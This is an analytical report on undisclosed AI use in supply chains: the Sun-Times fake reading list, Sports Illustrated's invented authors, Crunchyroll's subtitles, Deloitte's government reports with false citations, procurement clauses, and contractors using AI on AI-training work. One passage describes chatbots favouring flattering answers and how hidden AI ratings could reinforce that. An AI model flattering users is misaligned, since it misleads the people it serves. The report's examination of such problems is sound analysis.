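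The Sun-Times's position changed over nine days. Lim first told Beres and Warzel that the section was "licensed content that was not created by, or approved by, the Sun-Times newsroom". A longer statement the same day, reproduced in full in *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025), also called it unacceptable that the paper had not told readers where the section came from. On 29 May Bell published a roughly 2,400-word apology that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval.

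| Party | Rule on AI in May 2025 | Whom it held responsible | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Buscaglia | King Features' ban | Himself | Apologised and began checking his other articles |
| King Features | A ban that covered freelancers | Buscaglia | Dropped him and contacted the newspapers that had acquired the supplement |
| Chicago Sun-Times | A draft that it had not finalised | King Features at first, then also itself | Did not charge subscribers for the edition, removed it from the e-paper, and changed its rules on outside content |
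| The Philadelphia Inquirer | A policy against using AI to produce content | King Features and its writer | Removed the supplement from its digital edition and began looking at better vetting |

The Inquirer did less than the Sun-Times. Its report on the affair mentions no compensation, and its editor, Gabriel Escobar, said only that the paper was "looking at ways" to improve the vetting of supplements.

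Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, did not really blame the newspapers' editors for trusting a respected supplier, and argued that King Features should have edited the supplement thoroughly. That would have been efficient, because one edit at King Features would have protected every newspaper that bought the section. But both papers had put their names on the cover, and the Chicago cover did not mention an outside supplier. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that newspapers usually label licensed content. A paper that presents bought work as its own is vouching for it to readers, so it should at least find out whether anyone has edited it. The Sun-Times could have checked by asking King Features for the editor's name.

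### Why the ban did not work

King Features relied on Buscaglia to follow its AI ban or disclose a violation, because his drafts would have looked similar whether or not he had used AI. He told the Sun-Times that he had also used AI for his other stories in the section, eWeek reported. A King Features spokeswoman declined to answer Ragan's written questions about the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether freelancers had to sign it or whether the company had ever enforced it.

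The ban may even have discouraged honesty, as AI bans often did in surveys by Hwang and colleagues, though Buscaglia has not given that as his reason.

It also did not extend up the chain. The Inquirer called the AI use a violation of its internal policies, but its staff had not written the supplement. In their 20 May statements, neither newspaper cited a contract term requiring King Features to keep AI out or check for it. K&L Gates's AI policy had the same gap in *Lacey*.

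Checking the list would have taken very little work, and it would not have required an AI detector or an admission that AI was used. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, so an editor who looked up one at random would have had a 67% chance of finding a fake. Looking up two would have raised that to about 90%, and three to about 98%.

A fact check would catch false statements but not AI use. If ChatGPT had happened to name 15 real books, the list would have passed the check but still broken the ban. That hardly matters for a reading list, since readers mainly need the books to exist. A publisher that wants human writing for its own sake would have to ask for notes and drafts as well as check the facts.

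### Sports Illustrated's invented authors

In 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published articles credited to invented authors with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said the articles were product reviews licensed from an outside company, AdVon Commerce.

AdVon had assured Arena that people wrote the articles. In the part of its statement that Gizmodo quoted, Arena said AdVon's policy was to run "counter-AI software on all content". But AdVon was checking its own work, and software that looks for AI text can't reveal that an author is imaginary. AdVon had let its writers use pen names, supposedly to protect their privacy.

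Whether AI wrote the reviews is still in dispute. Arena said AdVon had "assured us" that humans had written and edited them all, according to CBS News, while Futurism stood by its report. An unnamed person at the magazine had told Futurism that AI was involved "no matter how much they say that it's not", as PBS reported. An assurance from a company defending its own conduct is weak evidence, and so is one anonymous source. If the articles had carried real names, a reporter could have called those people and asked.

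AdVon's promise of human authorship neither prevented the problem nor helped Arena detect it. Poynter reported that Arena said it continually monitored its partners and was "in the midst of a review" when Futurism published its story. Arena then removed the articles and ended the partnership, citing the pen names AdVon had admitted using, not the promise about AI. Arena mostly used that promise to deny the accusation of AI use.

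### "ChatGPT said"

Crunchyroll, a streaming service for Japanese animation, had a firmer rule. A company source told Nwaenie that its agreement with a subtitle vendor barred AI-generated subtitles (*Crunchyroll Investigates Controversial ChatGPT AI Subtitles*). A few months earlier, Crunchyroll's head had said the service was "not considering" using AI (Garside, 2025, *Anime streaming site Crunchyroll accidentally leaves ChatGPT listed in subtitles*).

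On 1 July 2025 a viewer found that a line in the German subtitles of a new series, *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show*, began with "ChatGPT said". Engadget's *Crunchyroll blames third-party vendor for AI subtitle mess* confirmed the error and found the English subtitles little better. Crunchyroll told Engadget that a third-party vendor had used AI "in violation of our agreement" and that it was investigating.

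The clause was in the right contract, between the company that showed the subtitles and the one that supplied them. It did not prevent the use of AI, which a paying customer discovered. Any German speaker who watched the scene before release would probably have noticed the line, so apparently none did. The clause gave Crunchyroll a quick answer for the press and grounds for a complaint against the vendor, and perhaps for a refund. But Crunchyroll did not name the vendor, so its customers could not tell which other programmes the same firm had subtitled.

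Anime News Network reported that the words "ChatGPT said" had disappeared from the line by 2 July. Removing such a label does not improve a bad translation. That autumn, viewers complained about new subtitle errors that they blamed on AI (AnimeMojo's *Crunchyroll Responds To Subtitle Controversy For Fall 2025 Anime Lineup*), though they could point only to the errors, not to a line like "ChatGPT said".

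| Case | Promise about AI | Who was supposed to check | Who found the problem | What the promise achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat Index" | King Features' ban on its freelancers | Nobody, as far as anyone has established | A book blogger | Grounds for dropping the writer |
| Sports Illustrated | AdVon's assurance that humans wrote the reviews | AdVon itself | Futurism | A defence for the publisher |
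| Crunchyroll | A contract term that barred AI subtitles | Unknown | A viewer | Grounds for blaming the vendor |

We can't tell from these cases how often such promises work, because freelancers who obey a ban on ChatGPT don't make the news, and nobody has counted how many obey. But the cases do show that a buyer who relies on the promise alone may learn of a breach from its own customers.

### Dropping the lowest contractor

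King Features' only reported penalty was to end Buscaglia's contract. Dropping a freelancer is quick and costs a company almost nothing, and it happens outside publishing too. Contractors hired to train ChatGPT also reportedly lost their work for using AI. King Features could fairly say that Buscaglia had broken its rule and embarrassed two clients, and he said himself that he was "fully accountable".

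But Buscaglia could not appoint an editor or set a budget. He told Beres and Warzel that he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though King Features may not have paid that rate. He also said that people who wanted so much content knew he couldn't write "48 stories or whatever it's going to be". After the national publicity about his unchecked list, Buscaglia will probably check the next one. Without an editor, a replacement's draft would reach newspapers in the same way.

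The Sun-Times changed more. A spokesman told Ragan that all licensed content must now state its source and not look like the newsroom's own work. A new Standards team that includes newsroom editors reviews this content. The rule covers undisclosed errors and makes the organisation whose name is on the cover responsible for checking.

Reviewing such inserts will cost money, though, at a paper where Telander says almost one in five employees had recently left. The insert was cheap partly because the Sun-Times paid nobody to read it. Once the cost of an editor's time is included, the paper may find that such sections aren't worth buying, which would also protect readers. Nobody has published figures on what the team reviews or catches.

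The corrections could not reach everyone either, because both papers could delete their digital copies but not the printed ones. A reference librarian told 404 Media that library patrons kept asking for the invented books over the summer.

### The five questions

| Question | "Heat Index" | Sports Illustrated | Crunchyroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | No: Buscaglia did not tell King Features, and readers could not see that the section came from outside | No: readers saw invented authors, and the use of AI is still in dispute | No: a stray line in the subtitles gave it away |
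| Does a named party answer? | Partly: Buscaglia and Bell accepted blame, but King Features did not explain its editing | No: the named authors did not exist, and Arena pointed to AdVon | Partly: Crunchyroll promised a fix but blamed a vendor that it did not name |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly: anyone can look up a book, but not how King Features handled the draft | Hardly: reporters exposed the authors, but not how AdVon had produced the text | Partly: viewers could read the subtitles, but not the vendor's records |
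| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly: the writer lost a client and the Sun-Times gave up revenue, while King Features faced no reported penalty | Partly: AdVon lost the partnership, and Arena suffered embarrassment | Unclear: Crunchyroll announced an investigation, but no penalty for the vendor has come to light |
| Was the record corrected? | Partly: both papers removed the digital section, but the fake titles kept circulating | Partly: Arena deleted the reviews | Partly: the telltale words disappeared within about a day, which did not fix the translation |

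## Deloitte's government reports and the contract clauses on AI use

In the Chicago Sun-Times and Crunchyroll cases, a supplier stood between the client and the people who used AI. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, gave the Australian government a report with invented references, but here the firm's own staff had used the AI tools. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had hired Deloitte, later released the letters the two exchanged about the errors, and neither side mentioned a subcontractor. The report therefore seems to have passed directly from the people who used AI to the end client.

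Several governments have written contract terms to make suppliers disclose AI use. The Deloitte case is a fairly easy test of these terms because it involved only one handoff, and a term that fails across one handoff is unlikely to work across three.

### A review of welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets the penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their welfare payments, and an IT system applies many of these penalties. After the department found cases in which the system did not follow the law, it hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the software's rules matched legislation and policy.

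| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | The department engages Deloitte |
| 4 July 2025 | Deloitte completes its 237-page final report |
| 14 August | The department publishes the report |
| 22 August | The *Australian Financial Review* reports academics' suspicions that Deloitte used AI |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI tools caused the errors |
| 8 September | The employment department asks for the final instalment back |
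| 26 September | Deloitte delivers a corrected report |
| 3 October | The department publishes the corrected report |
| 8 October | Finance officials tell senators that Deloitte has paid the refund |
| 14 October | Deloitte's chief executive apologises |
| 3 February 2026 | The department replaces the report again |

The most senior official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations announced the report's release on 14 August, in the *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). News reports usually put its first publication in July.

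Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors in Deloitte's report when he came to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He told the Associated Press (2025) that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors. A journalist sent the department a list that included two books Crawford had never written, one of them cited on five pages, and an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. Deloitte had also given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support advice on software design, although according to the journalist it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

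The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in Deanna Amato's case against the Australian government. Rudge considered this the most serious error because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

The department had the final report for almost six weeks before publishing it, and evidently nobody there looked up the references. A national newspaper reported the errors eight days after publication.

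### Two uses of AI, one of them approved

Deloitte described two separate uses of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the panel of firms from which agencies hire advisers. The department released the letter (Department of Finance, 2025).

The employment department had agreed to one of Deloitte's uses of AI. After Deloitte submitted a proposal covering the tools, risks and safeguards, the department let it analyse the software's code with a ChatGPT-based system that ran on the department's own cloud account.

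The other use came just before delivery, when staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the tool a source list, the draft citations and a style guide. A person reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. *JAMA*'s 2026 rules ban authors from using AI for this kind of work on references, though a consultant could easily have thought it too minor to mention.

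Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the sources. It acknowledged that the team had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. Like K&L Gates in *Lacey*, Deloitte had sensible rules, but they did not prevent the false citations.

Deloitte and the employment department then disagreed about what Deloitte had told the department. Deloitte told Finance that it had informed the department of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible for the review, replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement to Finance in writing. Deloitte replied to her on 26 September but did not mention the request.

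The corrected report was the first version to disclose any AI use. Paoli (2025) noted in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the corrected text named Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. But by Deloitte's account, the new passage recorded only "the agreed use" of AI on the code. Deloitte's list of changes includes no disclosure of the tools that produced the false references.

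The department's public statements also did not disclose the AI use that went wrong. When the department replaced the report, its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* acknowledged incorrect footnotes but did not mention AI. The corrected report disclosed the AI use that the client had approved, but readers could learn about the use that went wrong only from a newspaper or the released letters.

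### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte wrote in a note added to the corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*).

There are good reasons to believe much of this. The main findings concern software, and Deloitte says it used the citation tools only after finishing the analysis. The findings were also unwelcome to the client. Deloitte found "substantial issues" and could not assure the government that the system complied with the law, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens, who opposed the government on this issue, also cited a separate Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation, which found that the system had unlawfully cancelled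 more than 1,000 people's payments.

Deloitte called its review of the errors independent, although its own chief risk officer directed it. It sent the department a copy of the report with every change marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution". If Deloitte could delete a source without weakening the finding it supported, the finding probably never depended much on that source. Rudge thought Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

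The Amato passage is harder to dismiss, because what a court decided is part of the substance of a report on legal compliance. The correction was also incomplete. In February 2026, four months after a review that Deloitte had described as comprehensive, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a third version of the report "to address identified corrections".

The findings about the code probably stand, but someone outside Deloitte should have checked the legal discussion. Unlike the European regulators in the GVK Biosciences case, the Australian department kept everything that nobody had shown to be wrong. The Ombudsman's work makes that decision easier to defend because it supports the report's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the rest of the report is reliable.

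The people most affected had no say in this and no contract with Deloitte. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the final report, Deloitte wrote that the work was solely for the government and that "we accept no duty of care to any other person or entity". According to the Greens, the system suspended payments to more than 280,000 people in the first quarter of 2025.

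### A refund of 22%

Rishniw asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11, arguing that the department had agreed to pay it for a report that met professional standards. According to the Greens, Finance officials told a Senate hearing a month later that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price. Joanne Gorton, Deloitte's chief executive in Australia, apologised the following week, after the secretary and a minister had both said publicly that the firm should. She wrote in her letter to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

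The department got the refund quickly, without having to sue, prove negligence or show that any welfare recipient had suffered. This was possible because it had tied a payment to the final report, which gave it a specific sum to ask for.

The payment schedule also determined the size of the penalty, which had little to do with how serious the errors were. If the department had paid in eight equal instalments, it would have recovered 12.5% of the price by the same argument. The penalty is a weak deterrent too. A firm that expected clients to catch it one time in ten, and to recover 22% each time, would expect to lose about 2% of its fees. Deloitte probably lost more from bad publicity, but a less famous firm would get less of it.

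Greens senator Barbara Pocock wanted all of the money back. The department would have found it hard to justify demanding a full refund while still relying on the report's findings.

The government also had a stronger sanction available. *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for Senate hearings, reports that the department suspended another supplier, McNair yellowSquares, from the same advisory panel in August 2024. An outside inquiry blamed the incidents on one employee who had ignored company policy. McNair's managing director resigned, and Finance kept the suspension in place for a year.

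No similar suspension of Deloitte is publicly known. In the second half of 2025 the firm held at least four other federal consultancies, each worth more than A$2 million. Finance publishes regular reports on breaches of its supplier code on contracts of that size, and has so far listed none. The welfare review, at A$440,000, was too small to be included in those reports.

### The same mistake in Newfoundland

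In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page plan for its health workforce. The province had paid Deloitte Canada just under C$1.6 million for the plan, in eight instalments (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). On 22 November a local news site, The Independent, reported that the plan cited papers that did not exist, some of them to support its cost-effectiveness calculations. One false citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

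Deloitte Canada said it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" but not to write the report. It stood by its recommendations and promised corrections. The two news accounts don't mention a subcontractor here either. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, so the Australian refund had no legal effect on Deloitte Canada. The refund could still have prompted Deloitte Canada to recheck its recent reports, but a news site found these errors six weeks later.

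No refund has been reported. According to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026), the province revised its contract templates on 2 December, ten days after the story, and introduced new bidding forms on 15 January 2026. The province's accounting body was also investigating Deloitte. Federal purchasing officials told the Canadian Press that they now require suppliers to identify AI use in advance (Medicine Hat News, 2025).

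In another scandal, the province's ten-year education plan contained AI-generated errors that supplier rules would not have covered. The two researchers who wrote the plan said the errors had probably entered after they submitted their draft to the government. The education department later appeared to accept this and promised to verify its own use of AI. Contract terms on AI nearly always bind the supplier, but a client that edits the work can also introduce errors, which will then appear under the supplier's name.

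### What the clauses require

Australia already had suitable contract terms. Its Digital Transformation Agency published model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). A UK procurement note lists questions officials can ask bidders. The US General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause went furthest on disclosure, but the agency proposed a narrower version in June.

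| | Australia's model clauses | UK procurement note | GSA's first draft | Newfoundland's forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional | Optional guidance, updated in February 2025 | Replaced by a narrower clause | In use since January 2026 |
| What triggers disclosure | Any AI use in providing the service, which needs written approval first | A question in the tender documents, if the buyer includes one | Award of a contract for AI capabilities, with disclosure due within 30 days | A bid, which must declare all intended or potential uses |
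| Does it reach subcontractors? | Only for banned AI systems | No | Indirectly: the contractor answers for its AI providers | No separate term reported |
| Records | Which systems, how the supplier used them, and what data they handled | None | Documents showing compliance, and logs for 90 days after a security incident | None reported |
| Who may inspect | The agency, on request | The buyer may seek clarification or visit | The government may request documents and test the AI system | The province may audit AI use |
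| Cost of a breach | No fixed sum | None | No fixed sum for failing to disclose | No fixed sum reported |

The Australian approval rule covers AI use "for the provision" of goods or services, so a consultant would need permission even for background research, according to the law firm Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*. Subcontractors get much less attention, although for security reasons the supplier must keep banned systems, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, out of its whole supply chain, including firms with which it has only an indirect relationship.

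Extending the approval rule to subcontractors and other third parties would take little extra wording. A sample clause in law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) bars a supplier from letting "any subcontractor or third party" use AI on the work without the customer's express approval. The supplier remains responsible for whatever those parties do.

The Department of Finance has added AI terms to its templates for the panel from which the employment department hired Deloitte. Agencies now choose whether to ban or allow AI. If they allow it, suppliers may use only approved systems and must check the output and keep detailed records. The email announcing the change is undated, so it is unclear whether the Deloitte affair prompted it.

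The UK government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023) is mostly about how suppliers write their bids. It suggests asking suppliers whether they used AI "to assist in any part of your tender submission" and whether they have checked the result. It also suggests a question about AI in the service itself. The note compares using AI to hiring a bid writer, which suppliers may also do.

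The answers to these sample questions are for information only and "should not be scored or taken into account" in judging a bid. This removes one reason to lie, but it also leaves little reason to check the answers. Buyers may ask and score further questions of their own.

Under GSA's stricter March draft, a contractor "must disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract". Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) criticised the agency for releasing the draft through a routine contract update, with a short comment period, instead of ordinary rulemaking. GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

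GSA's draft set no specific penalty for concealing AI use, so an agency would have had to rely on its ordinary rights under the contract. The draft did let the government stop using an AI system that performed badly. If the government ended a contract because the system broke GSA's rules against ideological bias, the contractor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system.

According to PilieroMazza (2026), the June version limited the clause to contracts in which a large language model processes government data and set more detailed duties for the contractors it still covered. The clause's title changed from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within them. The final clause, which took effect in October according to Will, normally excludes tools that contractors use internally.

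### The Deloitte case under each clause

Australia's model clauses would have helped the department most. They were published almost three months after the department hired Deloitte, but it could have added them when it amended the contract on 10 June 2025. Nothing in the released letters suggests that it did. Under the clauses, using MyAssist on the citations without written approval would have been a clear breach. Deloitte would also have had to give the department a record of what its staff had done, which might have avoided the argument over who knew the cause.

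It's less likely that the clauses would have kept the false references out. Deloitte's staff had already ignored an internal policy on telling the client, though a contractual duty might have carried more weight. They had also checked the output, as the clauses require, but not well enough.

Mallesons also points out that the record-keeping duty requires suppliers to hand over records only while they are still using AI to deliver the service. Deloitte had finished the report seven weeks before the journalist called, so by the time the department would have asked for the records, Deloitte could have argued that it no longer had to supply them.

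The UK questions would have made almost no difference, because in December 2024 Deloitte could have honestly described its plans to use AI on the code or said that it had none yet. A bidder is unlikely to predict that somebody will paste a reference list into a chatbot six months later. Newfoundland's form also covers "potential" uses, but a cautious firm will answer yes to everything, so the province will learn very little. The province's power to audit later is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the firm predicted.

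GSA's draft would not have applied, because the department was buying a review, not an AI system. If an official had added it anyway, Deloitte would have had to list its AI systems by 22 January 2025, long before it needed the citation tools. The draft also required 30 days' notice of any planned material change to that list. Few teams with a report due would wait a month to use a tool for formatting footnotes, so they would probably use it without disclosing it.

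GSA's later focus on data would not have addressed the errors in Deloitte's reference list. Deloitte stressed in its letter that MyAssist runs in a private cloud where outsiders cannot see the prompts, but the tool seems to have introduced the errors even though it kept the list confidential.

None of these texts requires a copy or link for every source cited. Such a rule would have exposed the errors before publication, and it would work whether or not anyone admitted to using AI. The department could check a sample of the sources. If one reference in ten were false, checking 20 at random would find at least one false reference about 88% of the time.

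### What suppliers object to

Mallesons, which broadly favours the Australian clauses, warns agencies against copying them without thought. Requiring separate approval for every use of AI could delay a large project. Suppliers will probably pass the cost of detailed records on to the client. Suppliers must also be able to show that nobody in their supply chain used a banned system, which many cannot prove to an auditor.

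The firm's best point is that the model clauses require checks to ensure that an AI system's output is accurate, which no supplier can guarantee. A supplier can promise that a person has checked whatever it delivers, which is also the promise the client needs.

American contractors were more worried about liability. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists changes to the June version that suppliers could seek. These include protection for trade secrets when the government asks for documents, a cap on the cost of removing an AI system, and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract.

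These requests are reasonable, but the objection to approving every use is strong. If permission takes too long, workers will hide small uses, and Deloitte's errors came from a small use. An agency could approve routine tools in advance and require separate approval only when workers use AI on evidence, such as references, quotations or data. The objection to keeping records is much weaker for a report like Deloitte's, since Deloitte should have had the sources anyway.

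### Enforcement so far

Nobody seems to have published a case of a government penalising a supplier for breaking one of these AI clauses. The Australian refund was based on the report's quality, not on a disclosure term.

In August 2026, Robles (2026) reported in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* that a US contract appeals board had found that a contractor might have used AI to fake financial documents in a dispute over payment. A legal expert told Robles that the government was "fully unprepared for how bad" this kind of fraud would get. The board did not establish that AI had made the documents. It probably did not need to, since a record forged by a person would be no better as evidence. The ruling shows a tribunal examining suspicious documents, as the judges did with false citations, rather than applying a disclosure rule.

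Insurers have moved faster than governments. In July 2025 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for much of the US market published forms excluding generative AI. Rosanes reports that by the end of July 2026 insurers had filed 4,078 such exclusions with state regulators, and that more than half were in force. The broadest form excludes any claim arising out of generative AI. If a builder used AI for one estimate, an insurer could refuse a later claim on that project.

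The standard forms that Rosanes describes cover injuries, property damage and advertising, so they would not obviously apply to a misleading report. But some of the filings concern errors and omissions insurance, which covers bad professional work. If such an exclusion applies, a client that wins damages over a faulty report may be able to collect only what the supplier itself can pay.

The exclusions could also discourage disclosure, because a supplier who tells the client about AI use creates evidence that its insurer could later use to refuse a claim. But an insurer that asks about AI before selling a policy may get a more careful answer than a client does, because the supplier could lose its cover if the answer is false. Rosanes reports what insurers have filed but doesn't cover how insurers or suppliers have behaved since.

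Governments are not well placed to find out which clauses work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including GSA. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from such purchases, including which contract terms had helped. All four agreed to start, but the lessons will come from contracts for AI, not from the ordinary consultancy work in which Deloitte's errors appeared.

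### The five questions

| Question | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | Partly: the department approved AI for the code, but learned about the citations only after publishing the report | No: Deloitte acknowledged using AI on citations after a news site had exposed them |
| Does a named party answer? | Yes: Deloitte took responsibility towards its client, though it accepted no duty to the people affected | Partly: Deloitte promised corrections, but no refund has come to light |
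| Can outsiders check? | Partly: anyone can look up a reference, and freedom of information law opened the letters, but Deloitte's prompts are still private | Partly: anyone can look up a reference, and the province may now audit AI use under new contracts |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly: Deloitte lost 22% of the fee and apologised, while the department got money back for a report it had not checked | Not yet, as far as is known: the accounting body was still investigating in January 2026 |
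| Was the record corrected? | Mostly: the department replaced the report twice, but its notices did not tell readers that AI had caused the errors | Unclear: Deloitte said in November 2025 that it was revising the citations |

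## People hired to train AI models who used AI to do it

No government is known to have enforced its AI clauses, but Mercor, an American company, dismisses people who break the ones in its contracts. Mercor sells AI laboratories human feedback data, which consists of ratings, corrections and sample answers that people write and laboratories use to train or test AI models. Its contracts ban the use of AI for this work, and some contractors have used it anyway.

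OpenAI, one of the clients, makes the chatbot that many of those contractors probably used. It should be the buyer most likely to recognise AI-written work, but reviewers on its projects have to rely on their own judgement.

### From the laboratory to the rater

An AI lab decides what feedback it needs and orders it from a vendor such as Mercor. The vendor hires individual contractors, sometimes through a separate recruiter, and other contractors review their work.

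Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients.

One interviewee, whom he calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. She found Mercor through a recruiter's advertisement, and an AI system interviewed her. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers called the buyer only "the client" and never told her whose model she was training.

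That secrecy rules out a duty to tell the end client directly, since Katya didn't know the client's name.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed. In a typical task, the contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several ChatGPT answers. The instructions cover flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

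Laboratories usually use such ratings to train a chatbot in two steps. They first train a second model to predict which answers people will rate highly. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. A few hundred raters can therefore influence millions of conversations.

### What the laboratory loses

According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions, and OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost around $200. If an expert had pasted the question into ChatGPT, OpenAI would have paid around $200 for its own model's answer and trained on it as if a specialist had written it.

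Hidden AI use does similar damage to ratings. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better passes on the chatbot's preference. If that chatbot tends to favour flattering answers, the ratings could reward the flattery that Project Lily's reviewers are meant to reduce.

AI-assisted work can also be good and still not be what the buyer needs. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared summaries of medical abstracts that people seemed to have written themselves with summaries that seemed to come from AI. The AI summaries kept more of the essential terms (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity against 27% for the human ones. They would have suited a buyer who only wanted good summaries, but a buyer who wanted the views of 100 different people would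 have received something closer to one view repeated 100 times. Wyeth's plan to reuse its drafts had the same problem.

The best-known fear is model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse and worse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper that found indiscriminate training on such text can remove information that was in the original data.

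The extent of the threat to the laboratories is disputed. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when researchers added AI text to the original human data instead of replacing it. Laboratories also train on AI output deliberately. For example, Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, has a model judge answers against written principles. International Business Times notes that the dismissals of contractors do not prove that OpenAI's models have collapsed.

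The stronger complaint is that hidden AI use leaves the data mislabeled. A laboratory that knows which answers came from a model can filter them out, give them less weight or use them for something else. If the contractor has passed them off as human, the laboratory can't do any of this, and it may also be testing its models against answers that a model wrote.

A ban on AI would not guarantee careful human judgement either. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told 404 Media about trying to sabotage the training by rating answers at random or choosing the worst one. A check for AI use would not have caught this, because a person made the ratings.

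### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom had worked for Mercor. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had been removed for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

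A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company hires experts for their expertise and judgement, and that "Our contracts strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The company said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes experts from a project when it confirms they have used AI.

The contractors spoke anonymously, but the statement confirms the ban and the removals. The number of people caught is unclear. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1% or 20%.

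The OpenAI projects ban AI use, and some contractors review others' work, including for signs of it. King Features had a similar ban, but nobody was checking for violations.

Under their instructions, reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector (software that estimates whether a model wrote a text) because such tools "are not reliable". They may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to check grammar with Grammarly. They should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and they should not tell the contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

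### Scale AI's experts

Scale AI supplied Google with training data through a programme called Bulba Experts, which it was supposed to staff with authorities in relevant fields. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarised internal documents, obtained by *Inc.* magazine, about the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale's staff complained of "spam", meaning gibberish, false information and reasoning that GPT had generated. Supervisors were advised to check entries with an AI detector called ZeroGPT.

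A former manager in charge of approving contributors' work told *Inc.* that clients sometimes required people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked the degrees. The manager also said Scale once assigned 800 spammers to one team. Former contractors said many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them all. Some who were caught came back. Memos also called for excluding or removing all contributors from some countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which punished honest workers there for other people's spam.

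Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards is hard to refute, because the leaked documents can show that spam reached Scale's reviewers but not how much reached Google. However, the people removing the spam said they couldn't keep up, which makes the claim hard to believe entirely.

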